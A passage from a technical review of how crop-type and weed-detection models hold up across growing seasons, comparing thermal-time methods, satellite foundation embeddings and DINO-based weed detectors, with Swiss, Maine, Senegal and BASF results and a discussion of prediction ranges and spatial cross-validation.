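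Thermal time's advantage over random shifts was 8.7 points in Denmark, the coldest of the four regions, but only 0.7 to 2.3 points elsewhere, so it seems most valuable for a climate outside the range of the training data. These figures are for the best of four versions, which uses a small recurrent network to process the whole history of warming. Putting thermal time directly into the sines and cosines scored 82.1, so nearly all the gain comes from switching to thermal time.

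Nyborg and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in how the crops look, which depend on soil, terrain and variety. All the images are from 2017, so the experiment compares climates rather than years.

### Choosing the images by warmth

T³S (Thermal Time-based Temporal Sampling) acts earlier, when images are selected for the network. Turkoglu and colleagues compute the warmth accumulated by each image's date, divide the year's range of accumulated warmth into 24 equal bins, and take the least cloudy image from each bin. The network receives these images in order, without their dates.

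Suppose a place accumulates 3,600 degree-days in a year. Each bin covers 150 degree-days, which takes 30 days at a winter mean of 5 °C and about a week at 20 °C in July. The method thus takes more of its images from the weeks when crops change quickly. Images from different years match only approximately, because the bins divide each year's own total. In a year with 10% more warmth, each bin covers 165 degree-days, so the tenth image shows somewhat more developed crops.

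The table gives U-TAE's results on 50 crop types, in percent, averaged over the six pairings of one Swiss training year with a different test year.

| Images given to U-TAE | Overall accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced in the calendar | 71.2 | 5.1 |
| The same, with thermal encoding | 71.3 | 7.7 |
| Least cloudy in each calendar interval | 75.4 | 6.3 |
| Least cloudy, with thermal encoding | 76.4 | 6.3 |
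| T³S | 77.0 | 1.1 |

T³S was 5.8 points more accurate than even calendar spacing, but 4.2 of those points came from avoiding clouds, which is unrelated to crop growth. Thermal time added the other 1.6. Its contribution followed the expected pattern, though weakly, averaging about 1 point between the two warm years and about 2 points between a warm year and the cool one.

Calibration improved much more than accuracy. Picking clear images made the network more accurate but left its confidence too far from its accuracy, and only T³S brought the calibration error close to 1%. Better calibration would help an agency that sends inspectors to the parcels where a map is least certain, even if accuracy stayed the same. The gains were also larger with partial data. When the network was trained on 2021 and tested on 2022 using images only up to the end of June, T³S reached 68.2% accuracy and a calibration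 error of 3.4%, compared with 64.2% and 12.1% for the least cloudy images with thermal encoding.

Rare crops remained a problem. Mean IoU rose from 17.3% to 21.5%, but the rarest classes, such as hops, stayed at zero because one season contains too few examples of them.

Oddly, thermal encoding alone gained 15 points across European regions but almost nothing across Swiss years, where it was also erratic, adding 4 points for one pair of years and losing 8 for another. Turkoglu and colleagues attribute this to U-TAE relying on the order of the images and hardly at all on their dates. When they replaced the real dates in a French benchmark with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the network learned almost equally well. If they are right, the best place to introduce thermal time depends on the network. A later Swiss test by Lauber and colleagues supports this, since encoding helped one network far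 more than sampling did, although the season after the warm winter of 2024 remained the hardest with either method.

T³S needs no change to the network, so Turkoglu and colleagues could also apply it to Galileo, a foundation model for satellite data. Galileo's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.7%, still lower than U-TAE's with the same sampling.

T³S gave mixed results across regions. It raised a smaller network's accuracy from 36.5% to 57.7% when the network was trained in Denmark and tested in southern France, but only from 31.6% to 38.6% when the regions were swapped. The networks in the 2022 experiment, which were trained on three regions instead of one, did far better in Denmark. Measuring time by warmth evidently does not make up for training on a narrow set of regions.

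### When warmth is the wrong measure

All three methods were tested in temperate regions, where cold limits crop growth for part of the year. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that rain, day length and irrigation also drive crop development, particularly in the tropics.

*Analysis of the evolution of agroclimatic risks* (2021) reports that the rainy season in Mali's Ségou region has begun as early as 12 April and as late as 18 June. Farmers who depend on rain sow accordingly, so the same cereal crop can start two months apart in different years. Thermal time counted from 1 January would not reflect this difference. Where it is hot all year, degree-days build up at a nearly constant rate, so T³S would choose almost the same images as even calendar spacing.

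Day length can also determine when the season ends. *Association analysis of photoperiodic flowering time genes* explains that sorghum in West and Central Africa needs to ripen as the rains end, to fill its grain and avoid pests. Varieties there respond to shortening days, so they mature close to a fixed date even when sowing dates vary widely. *Agriculture in West Africa in the Twenty-First Century* reports that such traditional varieties dominate farms growing sorghum and millet, which made up 64% of the region's cereal production in 2000. The calendar is a better guide to their flowering than accumulated warmth.

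Sorghum plants also differ in their sensitivity to day length and temperature. In *Variation for Photoperiod and Temperature Sensitivity*, researchers classed 205 samples from a world collection as sensitive to day length but not to temperature, 19 as sensitive to both and 18 as sensitive to neither. Neighbouring farms could therefore grow the same crop on different schedules. The satellite study *Photoperiod controls vegetation phenology across Africa* found that day length matters more than rainfall to the timing of vegetation growth overall, though less so for some grasslands.

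Fields that share the same weather can be at different growth stages if only some are irrigated. *Application of the Random Forest Classifier to Map Irrigated Areas* describes an area where it rains from October to April. Rain-fed crops there green up around November and brown in May, while irrigated crops green up from June and brown by October. An index computed from the weather alone cannot give the right stage for both.

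For rain-fed crops, an alternative is to count from the start of the rains. *A slow rainy season onset is a reliable harbinger of drought* defines that start with a rule designed to match when farmers plant. The season starts with the first ten-day period that has at least 25 mm of rain and is followed by two periods that together have at least 20 mm. If three successive periods have 28, 12 and 9 mm, the season starts with the first. If they have 28, 5 and 10 mm, the first does not qualify, and the rule moves on to the next period. A mapping program could compute the start date from satellite rainfall data without any labels. This would show when a sorghum crop starts but not when it flowers, so the program would still need the calendar for the later stages.

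Late planting makes thermal time inaccurate in temperate regions too. If a flood delays corn by a month and the days average 20 °C, thermal time counted from January will be 600 degree-days ahead of the plants. Growth-stage normalisation handles this case, and probably irrigation as well, because it estimates the stage from the crop itself. But it needs enough clear images to trace the growth curve, and clouds are common during tropical rains.

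The choice of base temperature is a compromise even where warmth is the main driver of growth. Lauber and colleagues use 0 °C for every crop, because choosing a base for each crop would require already knowing the crop, which the map is meant to identify. *Phenotyping pearl millet for adaptation to drought* reports a base of 10 °C for pearl millet. A 15 °C day counts for 1.25 times as much as a 12 °C day with a base of 0 °C, but 2.5 times as much with a base of 10 °C (5 degree-days against 2). An index with a base of 0 °C therefore greatly understates how much a warm spring speeds up a heat-loving crop. A network could receive thermal time computed with several bases and learn which to use for each crop, but Nyborg and colleagues and Turkoglu and colleagues each used only one.

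Pham, Tetteh and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally transferable crop mapping with temporal encoding and deep learning augmentations*, gave each pixel 365 slots per band, one for each day, with zeros on days without a clear image. During training they randomly shifted the days and dropped observations to imitate early, late and cloudy seasons. They trained on 2018 data from the northern half of Brandenburg, in Germany, and mapped 14 crop types in the southern half for every year from 2010 to 2021, with little loss of accuracy. That is a longer test across years than either thermal method had in its original study. Random shifts also did well in the 2022 experiment. Together, these results suggest that a network can often learn to tolerate moderate changes in timing without temperature data.

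Thermal time is also of little use for a single photograph of a leaf or a weed, because there is no series to put in order. It could help growers decide when to take photographs. A grower who flies a drone at the same number of degree-days after sowing each year would photograph crops of a similar size, which removes one difference from the training pictures. Differences in light, soil and weed species would remain.

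### The general form of the idea

For a given crop y, the distribution of images x on date t, P(x | y, t), changes from year to year because the crop reaches its growth stages on different dates. Proponents of this view claim that the distribution at a given growth stage s, P(x | y, s), hardly changes. They conclude that engineers should find the variable that drives the cycle and index the data by it.

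This works only if the variable, or a good substitute for it, can be measured without labels, as temperature, rainfall and greenness can. The variable must also shift all the classes in similar ways, or at least in ways the model can learn. Warmth nearly meets this second condition for European cereals, but not for a mixture of rain-fed and irrigated fields.

If both hold, this approach has an advantage over unsupervised methods that learn from a model's own predictions. Thermometer readings do not depend on those predictions, so a poor model cannot corrupt the index or make it collapse over repeated seasons. But the approach corrects only the differences that the chosen variable causes, so any shift due to changes in soil or crop variety remains.

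An easy way to choose between candidate time variables is to plot labelled curves from past seasons against each one, since the curves should lie closer together on a better variable. Closer curves do not guarantee a more accurate map, however. In the tests by Long and colleagues, centring each series on its greenness peak separated corn from soybean in six spectral bands, compared with five for weekly images at fixed dates, but the fixed dates gave slightly higher accuracy.

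## The view that broad enough training data removes the problem

Thermal time helps only where engineers know that warmth drives crop development. A more ambitious proposal, which doesn't require this knowledge, is to train one model on so many places, seasons and plants that next year's fields resemble something in its training data. A spring that is very warm for Switzerland would be ordinary in much of southern France, so a model trained on both countries might cope with a very warm Swiss spring even if its training data included none.

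The argument for broad training data is that satellite images are plentiful while crop labels are scarce, and a model can learn a good deal from the images before anyone labels the crops in them. One well-funded group can pay for that pretraining once, and everyone else then needs only a few labels. The model also stays fixed while in use, so it cannot collapse the way a continuously adapting one can. The gain that Long and colleagues got from mixing two training years supports this view.

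### What breadth can fix

Suppose the training data pool several conditions, such as ordinary and warm springs. For an image x, a model fitted to the pool learns

P_train(y | x) = Σ_e π(e | x) P_e(y | x),

where P_e(y | x) is the chance of crop y under condition e, and π(e | x) is the share of the training examples resembling x that came from that condition. In an invented case, nine in ten training examples of an early greenness curve come from ordinary years, when it means winter barley, and one in ten from warm years, when it means wheat. The model will answer "barley" with 90% confidence, and in a warm spring it will be wrong every time.

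More examples in the same proportions would not change that answer. The model gets it right only if the input shows that the spring was warm, for instance through temperatures or later images. Broad training data therefore works where it includes the new conditions and the model can recognise them. It can't help with volunteer corn, which looks just like the crop.

### How satellite models learn without labels

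AlphaEarth and TESSERA, two foundation models for satellite data, each reduce a year of measurements at one 10-metre square of land to a short list of numbers called an embedding. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's model, whose embeddings have 64 numbers. An encoder network computes these numbers for each pixel from dated images of an area taken by several satellites. Decoder networks then use the embedding, a date and the details of a sensor to predict what that sensor measured on that date. The predictions improve only if the encoder captures more of the pixel's year in the 64 numbers. A further penalty spreads the embeddings evenly over a sphere, which stops the encoder from giving every pixel the same list.

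The training data included more than 3 billion observations covering about 1.1% of the Earth's land. These included radar, height measurements and climate records as well as ordinary images. Google has released yearly embeddings for the whole land surface from 2017 to 2024, so users can make crop maps without running the large model.

Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *TESSERA*, use a different training task. For each pixel they draw two random samples of 40 usable dates from the same year, taking both optical images from Sentinel-2 and radar from Sentinel-1, a satellite that can measure through cloud. The network turns each sample into 128 numbers, and a temporary extra stage expands these to 16,384 for training. Over a large batch of pixels, the program computes C_ij, the correlation between the i-th number from the first sample and the j-th number from the second. It then minimises

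Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + 0.005 Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij².

The first term is small when the two samples give the same numbers, so the network learns to ignore which days were cloudy. The second is small when different positions in the list carry different information. Without the second term, the network could keep the first term small by repeating one number throughout.

Both samples always come from the same pixel in the same year, and the network also receives the day of the year of each image. The task doesn't train it to recognize wheat in an early spring and wheat in a late spring as the same crop. If the embeddings are stable across seasons, their stability must come from the breadth of the data, which covers about 800 million pixel series from around the world between 2017 and 2024.

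To make a map, a user looks up the embeddings of some labelled pixels and trains a small classifier on them. Jaffer and colleagues did this with Austrian crop parcels. Using 1% of the labels, a classifier had an F1 score of 66% on TESSERA's embeddings and 37% on AlphaEarth's. Pretraining the encoder, rather than starting from random weights, raised the score on this task from 44% to 77%. Retraining it on data from the region added almost nothing, which supports the idea that one global model is enough. But they tested the classifier in the same country and season that supplied its labels.

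The gains from more data also level off on some tasks. When Brown and colleagues increased the amount of training data, accuracy in mapping African cropland stopped improving between 100 million and 1 billion observations, but accuracy in identifying American trees had not clearly levelled off at 3 billion.

### Six years in Maine

Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, tested how well AlphaEarth's embeddings carry over from year to year. They labelled 192 patches of Maine, each about 2.2 kilometres across, using the Cropland Data Layer, with its classes merged into cultivated and uncultivated land. They trained one random forest for each year from 2018 to 2023, using that year's embeddings, then tested all six forests on all six years with 20 patches kept out of training.

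The scores varied little between years. Forests tested on their own year scored between 93.4 and 94.3%. The forest trained on 2023 scored between 92.5 and 93.8% across the six years, so it lost about one percentage point at worst. The lowest scores came in 2019, and Mughees and colleagues could not find out why. They suspected clouds, but 2018 was cloudier over the full year and had some of the highest scores.

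This is strong evidence, but only for an easy task. Labeling every test pixel uncultivated would score about 82%, and land in Maine seldom switches between forest and field. A potato field that becomes a hay field stays "cultivated", so the test did not measure whether the embeddings could follow a change of crop. AlphaEarth's small loss across American seasons in Tong and Wang's seven-class test is better evidence that the embeddings are steady.

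Mughees and colleagues note that another group found AlphaEarth rather insensitive to time when it was used to predict yields and map tillage and cover crops. They suggest that when embeddings change little from year to year, this stability helps them transfer well but also makes them register change poorly.

A pixel's embedding can be thought of as the sum of a lasting part (soil, slope and climate), a weather part and a crop part. A classifier transfers between years if the weather part is small. To map crops, it also needs the crop part to be large, because the embedding of a field that goes from corn to soybean has to change. Pretraining that shrinks everything that varies between years shrinks both the weather part and the crop part. Stable accuracy in mapping cropland cannot show whether this has happened, because land that is cropland one year is usually cropland the next.

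Brown and colleagues did test for change, by training a classifier on labelled examples of American land whose cover had or had not changed. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 78%, compared with 72% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing. The embeddings therefore carry information about change, but the classifier still often missed changes or flagged land that had not changed.

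### Two years in Senegal

Farms in the groundnut basin of Senegal are a much harder test. Most fields are under a hectare, farmers alternate groundnuts with millet, and some plant two crops together. Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal*, trained classifiers on field surveys from 2018 and 2019, each with several hundred labelled plots. They compared the two kinds of embedding with two older inputs, the raw satellite series and statistics computed for each part of the season.

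All but the raw series did well in both directions at separating cropland from water, shrubs and buildings. A TESSERA classifier trained on 2019 data scored 96.1% on 2018 data, about the same as one trained on 2018 data. The results for five crop classes, shown in the table as percent accuracy, were very different.

| Trained on → tested on | TESSERA | AlphaEarth | Seasonal statistics | Raw series |
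|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 → 2018 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| 2019 → 2018 | 55.5 | 45.0 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| 2019 → 2019 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 64.7 |
| 2018 → 2019 | 62.6 | 36.4 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

Pretraining helped a lot. The embeddings stayed above the roughly 20% accuracy expected from random guessing, while the older inputs fell to about that level. But TESSERA still lost 29 points on 2018 when its labels came from 2019. AlphaEarth scored 36% on 2019, which is worse than always answering "millet", since millet made up about half of the labelled fields that year.

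Lisaius and colleagues suspect that the 2019 labels are poor. The surveyors recorded 78% of groundnut fields as mixed with a second crop in 2018 and none in 2019, which looks more like a change in how they filled in the form than a change in farming. TESSERA lost only 7 points in the other direction, which also fits this explanation. Scattered labelling errors tend to average out. In Maine, for example, the random forest agreed with people interpreting aerial photographs at 95.3% of 385 points, while the map that supplied its labels agreed at 91.7%. But a consistent difference in how two teams label fields does not average out, and a classifier learns it along with the crops.

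Poor labels may not be the only problem. The part of an embedding that stays the same from year to year could also cause errors where crops alternate. If the surveys covered many of the same plots, a classifier trained on 2019 data may have learned to associate a certain soil with millet, although the same soil grew groundnuts a year earlier. The study design cannot separate this effect from the labelling problem, so how much the change of year alone reduces performance remains unknown.

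TESSERA's pretraining data covered 2017 to 2024, including both of these seasons. This broad pretraining did not protect a map from the loss, even if most of the loss comes from the labels. All four people who ran the comparison also helped build TESSERA, so its lead over AlphaEarth needs independent confirmation.

### Weed models built on ordinary photographs

For weed and leaf models, the broad training data are photographs of all kinds of subjects. DINOv2, which Paul tried on rice leaves, and its successor DINOv3 are vision transformers, the newer kind of network that compares distant parts of an image. During training, a student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The largest version of DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled images.

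Schrag, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images*, used such models to find broad-leaved dock, a large meadow weed. Their labelled training pictures came from a ground robot on three Danish dairy farms in 2021. The test pictures came from drone flights over Swiss meadows between 2022 and 2024, so the country, camera, angle and season all differed. They cut the pictures into tiles, trained each model to say whether a tile contained dock, and scored it by its median F1 over 14 flights.

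ResNets, older patch-based networks, scored between 0.15 and 0.2 after training on the Danish pictures. An unsupervised method that matches the average and spread of the network's features between the two countries raised the score to 0.45. The best DINOv3 model reached 0.81 with no adaptation to the Swiss images. It was trained on Danish labels using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and changes only small added matrices.

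Schrag and colleagues credit the pretraining more than the type of network, but their experiment changed both at once. The score of 0.81 is also the best from many configurations compared on the drone pictures themselves, so a new user should expect a somewhat lower score.

Every model did badly on four flights, which the median doesn't reflect. On one of them, the best model found all the dock, but only 4% of the tiles it flagged contained any. Large dandelions, which are uncommon in the Danish pictures, caused many of the false alarms. Most of the models also labelled parts of a parked car as dock. DINOv3's features surely distinguish a car from a plant, but the classifier on top was trained only on pictures of Danish meadows, none of which included a car.

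This weakens the argument for broad training data. Pretraining may cover the whole world while the labels cover three farms, and the classifier learns which differences matter from the labels alone. AlphaEarth's failure in Argentina, after its classifier was trained only on American labels, fits this pattern, as does Paul's finding that DINOv2 brought hardly any gain on new collections of rice leaf images. A few thousand leaf photographs may be too few to train a classifier to pick out the useful DINOv2 features.

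### A system already in use

BASF, the chemical company, photographs trial plots to measure how well its herbicides work. In *Mitigating Domain Drift in Multi Species Segmentation with DINOv2*, Picon, Eguskiza and colleagues (2025) trained a system to label each pixel with one of 14 plant species, using images from Germany and Spain taken between 2018 and 2020. One version used a frozen DINOv2 network as its base, and the other used DeepLabV3, an older convolutional design. The table gives species F1 on held-out plots, on phone and camera images from 2023, and on drone images taken mostly in 2024.

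| Test images | DINOv2 | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out plots, 2019 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Spain, 2023 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Germany, 2023 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| United States, 2023 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Drone, all three countries | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The Spanish row comes closest to showing the effect of season alone, because the training data included many Spanish plots and a similar type of camera. DINOv2 lost about 6 points there and the older network lost 24. These estimates are rough, since the 2023 set has only 105 images, 36 of them Spanish. In the United States, which supplied no training images, DINOv2 lost half its score.

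When the system cannot identify the species, it can give a broader answer by adding up the probabilities within a plant group. Suppose it assigns 0.40 to soybean, 0.35 to barnyard grass and 0.25 to green foxtail. Soybean is the most likely single species, but the two grasses together have 0.60, so the system reports a grass. On the drone images, F1 rose from 0.44 for species to 0.68 for plant families and 0.88 for the split between grasses and broad-leaved plants.

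BASF now uses the system in its trials, which is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, though several of the researchers work for the company. Picon and colleagues still recommend adding training data from every region and sensor the system will meet. Broad pretraining did not help with kinds of damage missing from the labels. In 2023, the system's F1 score for curled leaves on weeds, which were almost absent from the training images, was 0.05.

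### A weaker result, and a company's claim

*DINOv3 Meets YOLO26 for Weed Detection in Vegetable Crops* (Deng and Lu, 2026) adds a small DINOv3 network to a standard detector. Deng and Lu first trained the network further on about 199,000 plant images, then trained the detector on labelled images of lettuce fields from 2025. Its mAP50 was 92.2% on other images from 2025, 41.5% on images from 2024 and 56.5% on images from 2021 to 2023. The standard detector scored 86.9%, 29.6% and 42.5% on the same three sets. Pretraining improved every score, but the improved detector's score on 2024 images was still less than half its score on 2025 images.

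Much of that drop has causes other than the year. The 2024 camera sat higher and took blurred, dim pictures, the earlier images came from hand-held phones, and the crops differed. The test on other years also scored only weeds, leaving out lettuce, which may be easier to detect. Still, pretraining on plant images that included unlabelled ones from these same seasons added only 1 point on the 2024 images and about 5 on the earlier ones.

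The larger network is also slow. It took 35 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card, compared with 12 for the standard detector, and the sprayer computer that Miller described has about 30 milliseconds to process each image.

Carbon Robotics, which makes machines that kill weeds with lasers, has gone further in collecting labels. In February 2026 it announced a Large Plant Model, which it says was trained on 150 million labelled plants and can deal with new weeds without retraining. If true, this would fix the weakness in the dock study, because the labels would be broad. But the claim is the company's own, and the number of plants is weak evidence of breadth without the number of fields, seasons and cameras behind them. In Maine, going from 60,000 labelled pixels to 8.6 million raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, because neighbouring pixels are so alike. An independent test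 would run the unchanged machine through several later seasons, on farms that supplied no training images, and count the weeds it missed and the crop plants it burned.

### Seasons after the training data ends

To replace yearly refitting, a model of this kind has to stay accurate in seasons later than any in its training data. The evidence so far does not show this. The dock and herbicide studies tested on seasons after their labels ended, but mostly changed the camera or the country as well. The Maine and Senegal studies kept the same places and sensors, but every year they tested came before the embedding models were released, and for TESSERA those years fall within the pretraining period.

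The 2025 season is the first that TESSERA's pretraining did not include. Researchers could freeze the encoder and a classifier trained on labels up to 2024, use them to map crops in 2025 and each later year, and compare them with a classifier trained on that year's labels. The labels for 2025 already exist in the American map and the Swiss declarations. The test should cover individual crops, not just cropland, and run long enough to include at least one bad season, because good results in a year like the training years would show little. If the frozen classifier's lead over the one retrained each year shrank over time, the likely causes would be slow changes, such as new varieties, a warming climate or new satellites, which no number of past images can contain.

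## How much past seasons say about the next one

A frozen model stays accurate only while later seasons resemble the ones it learned from, and the four views differ on how often they will. Researchers who favour broad training data expect past seasons, pooled over enough places, to include one like the next. Those who favour thermal time expect a new season to match old ones once they are aligned by accumulated heat instead of calendar date. Advocates of yearly refitting expect every season to bring conditions that past data doesn't cover. Advocates of unsupervised adaptation also expect new conditions, but think the changes will be simple enough to correct without labels.

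In a leave-one-year-out test, the held-out year stands in for the unknown season, but the test gives only one result per year, however many images the dataset has. *Intercomparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Remote Sensing-based In-season Crop Mapping* (2026) argues that crop mappers need accuracy figures from many years to cover a reasonable range of weather. It tests its methods on five unseen years, and the Swiss benchmark also has five.

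### Five held-out Swiss seasons

Lauber and colleagues labelled all of Switzerland with 73 classes of farmland and five of other land, and added daily temperatures to the images. Their evaluation covers 65 of the farmland classes, including some as similar as grain maize and silage maize. Some cantons lack declarations for 2019 and 2020, so those years are used only for training.

They compared three kinds of model. U-TAE is the network described at the start. TSViT compares the dates at each place before it compares places, and builds a separate summary for each crop class. They fine-tuned the smallest version of Galileo, the foundation model. The table gives each model's mean IoU in percent for its best configuration, which used thermal time in every case.

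| Held-out year | U-TAE | TSViT | Galileo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36.5 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
| 2022 | 37.6 | 50.0 | 31.3 |
| 2023 | 33.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 |
| 2024 | 33.2 | 44.6 | 28.3 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
| Mean | 35.8 | 48.1 | 30.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

TSViT beat U-TAE every year, by 10 to 14 points, so five seasons are enough to show which is better at rare crops, even though the scores vary from year to year. On hops, TSViT reached an IoU of 56% while U-TAE stayed at zero. When Lauber and colleagues merged the classes into arable land, grassland and permanent crops, the gap shrank to less than a point. The ranking also depends on the date. With images only up to the end of a given month, U-TAE had the higher mean IoU until August.

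Galileo's results suggest that broad pretraining does not remove the problem. It came last in every year, and its scores varied about as much as those of the other two models. With the pretrained part frozen and only the last stage trained on Swiss labels, the small version averaged 14.1% and a much larger version 20.6%. With a tenth of the training data, where pretraining should help most, Galileo scored 18.4%, just above U-TAE's 17.4% and far below TSViT's 30.8%. These results cover only one foundation model. Lauber and colleagues did not test AlphaEarth or TESSERA, and they found that fine-tuning the larger Galileo took too much compute.

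### Why 2024 was the hardest year

TSViT did worst in 2024, after a winter that had raised accumulated warmth by 53% by 1 April. U-TAE also did worst that year, but by only half a point compared with 2023, and Galileo scored the same in both years. All three had their lowest overall accuracy in 2024.

Without thermal time, TSViT often labelled two other autumn-sown cereals, rye and triticale (a cross between wheat and rye), as winter wheat in 2024. With thermal time, it correctly identified more than 70% of each, but it got hardly any better at spelt, another close relative of wheat.

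Across all five years, choosing the images by accumulated warmth raised TSViT's mean IoU from 36.0% to 37.4%. Encoding the dates as thermal time as well raised it to 48.1%. The table shows the gain in each year.

| Held-out year | Calendar dates | Thermal time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33.6 | 46.6 | 13.0 |
| 2022 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 10.7 |
| 2023 | 35.4 | 47.9 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 13.6 |
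| 2025 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 10.8 |

Thermal time did not change the ranking of the years. The three harder years gained a little more than the two easier ones, so the gap between the best and worst years fell from 9.5 to 6.7 points. But even the easier years gained more than 10 points, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with unusual weather. Thermal time seems to have made TSViT better at telling rare crops apart in any season, and only slightly less sensitive to the season. In overall accuracy, however, it removed most of the warm winter's effect, as 2024 trailed 2025 by 7.0 points with calendar dates and by 2.3 with thermal time.

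Lauber and colleagues conclude that temperature explains only part of the trouble in 2024. Their design can't identify the rest because it has no same-year test, in which a network trains on some 2024 fields and classifies others from that season. Without such a test, which Long and colleagues included in their American study, researchers can't distinguish a hard year from a large shift.

The published scores measure how much results vary between years, not how much accuracy a model loses because the season is new. Suppose a TSViT trained on same-year labels would score 55% in both 2022 and 2024. The change of season would then have lowered accuracy by 5 points in 2022 and about 10 in 2024. If the same-year network would instead score 55% in 2022 but only 50% in 2024, the change of season would have lowered accuracy by about 5 points each time, and 2024 would have been a harder year to map,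 perhaps because of cloud. The published scores are consistent with both cases.

### Copying an old map

Lauber and colleagues also scored two maps that use no images of the test year. One copies the previous year's declarations, and the other gives each pixel its most common label in three other years. For the earlier test years, some of those three years came after the test year, so nobody could have made the second map at the time. The table shows overall accuracy in percent for the four years they could test.

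| Test year | U-TAE | TSViT | Galileo | Previous year's map | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79.2 | 78.7 | 73.8 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| 2023 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| 2024 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| 2025 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

In 2024 both old maps did at least as well as every network. Copying an old map scores well because meadows, alpine pastures, orchards and vineyards stay where they are, and they cover most of the area being evaluated. On arable fields, where farmers rotate their crops, both maps were almost always wrong, so they can't be used to find this year's wheat.

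Mean IoU separates the models better. Over these four years, TSViT averaged 48.4%, reusing the previous year's map averaged 37.6%, and U-TAE averaged 35.7%. The old map scored slightly higher than U-TAE because many of the rarer classes are perennial, so its labels for them are still correct.

The copied map is also the steadiest of the five. Its accuracy is between 75.0 and 76.0% in every year because it ignores the images, so weather cannot affect it. A stable score is therefore poor evidence that a model copes with changing seasons. A network that has learned which land is permanent grassland will also look stable, particularly when the same fields appear in every year. The same doubt applies to the steady scores that Mughees and colleagues found in Maine, where land seldom changes between forest and field.

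### A range for the sixth season

An agency deciding whether to rely on TSViT would want to know how it will do next year. The five scores were 46.6, 50.0, 47.9, 44.6 and 51.3, with a mean of 48.1 and a standard deviation s of 2.7. If yearly scores follow a bell curve, the range that should contain a sixth score 95% of the time is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of seasons. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the new season's own variation and the 1/n for the uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier t is 2.78 for five seasons, instead of the familiar 1.96, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. The result is 48.1 ± 8.1, or roughly 40 to 56.

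Papers usually print such results as 48.1 ± 2.7, and readers can easily mistake this for the likely range of the next score. The actual likely range is three times as wide. Ten seasons with the same mean and spread would narrow it to 42 to 54, and a hundred would narrow it only to 43 to 53, because scores vary from season to season.

More images would not help. Each test year already has about 26,000 image squares, or more than 400 million pixels, but all of them went through the same spring. Suppose that a year's true score varies with a standard deviation of 2.7, and that scoring a sample of m fields adds a random error of 30/√m. The observed score then varies by

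√(2.7² + 30²/m).

With 100 fields this is 4.0, and with 10,000 or a million it is 2.7. Extra fields make the estimate of the model's 2024 score more certain, but they add almost no information about its score in 2026. The relevant sample size for predicting a new season is the number of past seasons, which is five in the Swiss benchmark.

The range of 40 to 56 is approximate. The formula assumes five independent scores, but the network tested on 2024 and the one tested on 2025 share four of their five training years. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues explain in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) that overlapping training sets make the variance of the scores hard to estimate. Shared training data probably makes the scores look more alike than five separate trials would, so the range may be too narrow. Lauber and colleagues also used a single random seed, so some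 of the variation between years may come from chance in training.

A cruder estimate doesn't assume a bell curve. If the sixth season comes from the same climate as the first five, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance of a new worst score next year is one in six. Likewise, there is a one in two chance that at least one of the next five seasons will be worse than all of the first five. An agency that plans around 2024's 44.6% as its worst case should expect to revise it.

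The test may also overstate future error. Holding out 2024 removed the most unusual winter from the training data, whereas a network in use in 2026 will have been trained on it. Roberts et al. (2017) warn that in ecology, holding out whole blocks of time or space can remove conditions that the finished model will have been trained on, making the error estimate too high for ordinary use. A second winter like that of 2024 should therefore increase error less than the first did, but a kind of drought missing from the archive might increase it just as much.

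### Test points too close to training points

Fields in the same season are not independent trials, and neither are fields close together. A clear example comes from forests. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) used records of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a random forest model that predicts the weight of wood per hectare from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil.

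They first tested it by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts ("folds") and holds out each in turn. With random folds, the predictions accounted for 53% of the variation in biomass, with an average error of 19%. They then grouped the data into 44 geographical clusters and held out whole clusters. The predictions accounted for 14% of the variation, and the error was 26%, little better than the 28% from guessing the average everywhere.

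Next they held out single points and removed all training data within a given distance of each. With no gap, the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in biomass. With a gap of 50 kilometres this fell to about 15%, and beyond 100 kilometres to nearly nothing. Forest biomass in the region is similar at points up to about 120 kilometres apart, so a random test point nearly always had a close neighbour in the training data with nearly the same biomass. The model had learned to use location. A random forest that received only the coordinates did just as well, and the satellite and climate data were distinctive enough to locate a pixel to within about 25 kilometres. The near-perfect scores of leaf-disease networks in fields they were trained on probably have a similar cause.

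Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial cross-validation can be as misleading as random cross-validation. They treated a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they knew the real error at every pixel. They then drew 500 samples of 500 training points under each of three sampling plans and compared the estimated error with the real one. When the points were spread over the whole area, random folds gave nearly the right answer. When the points were clustered, random folds were too optimistic. Geographical folds were too pessimistic under all three plans, because they tested the model only at places far from any training point, and most of the map was not that far from one.

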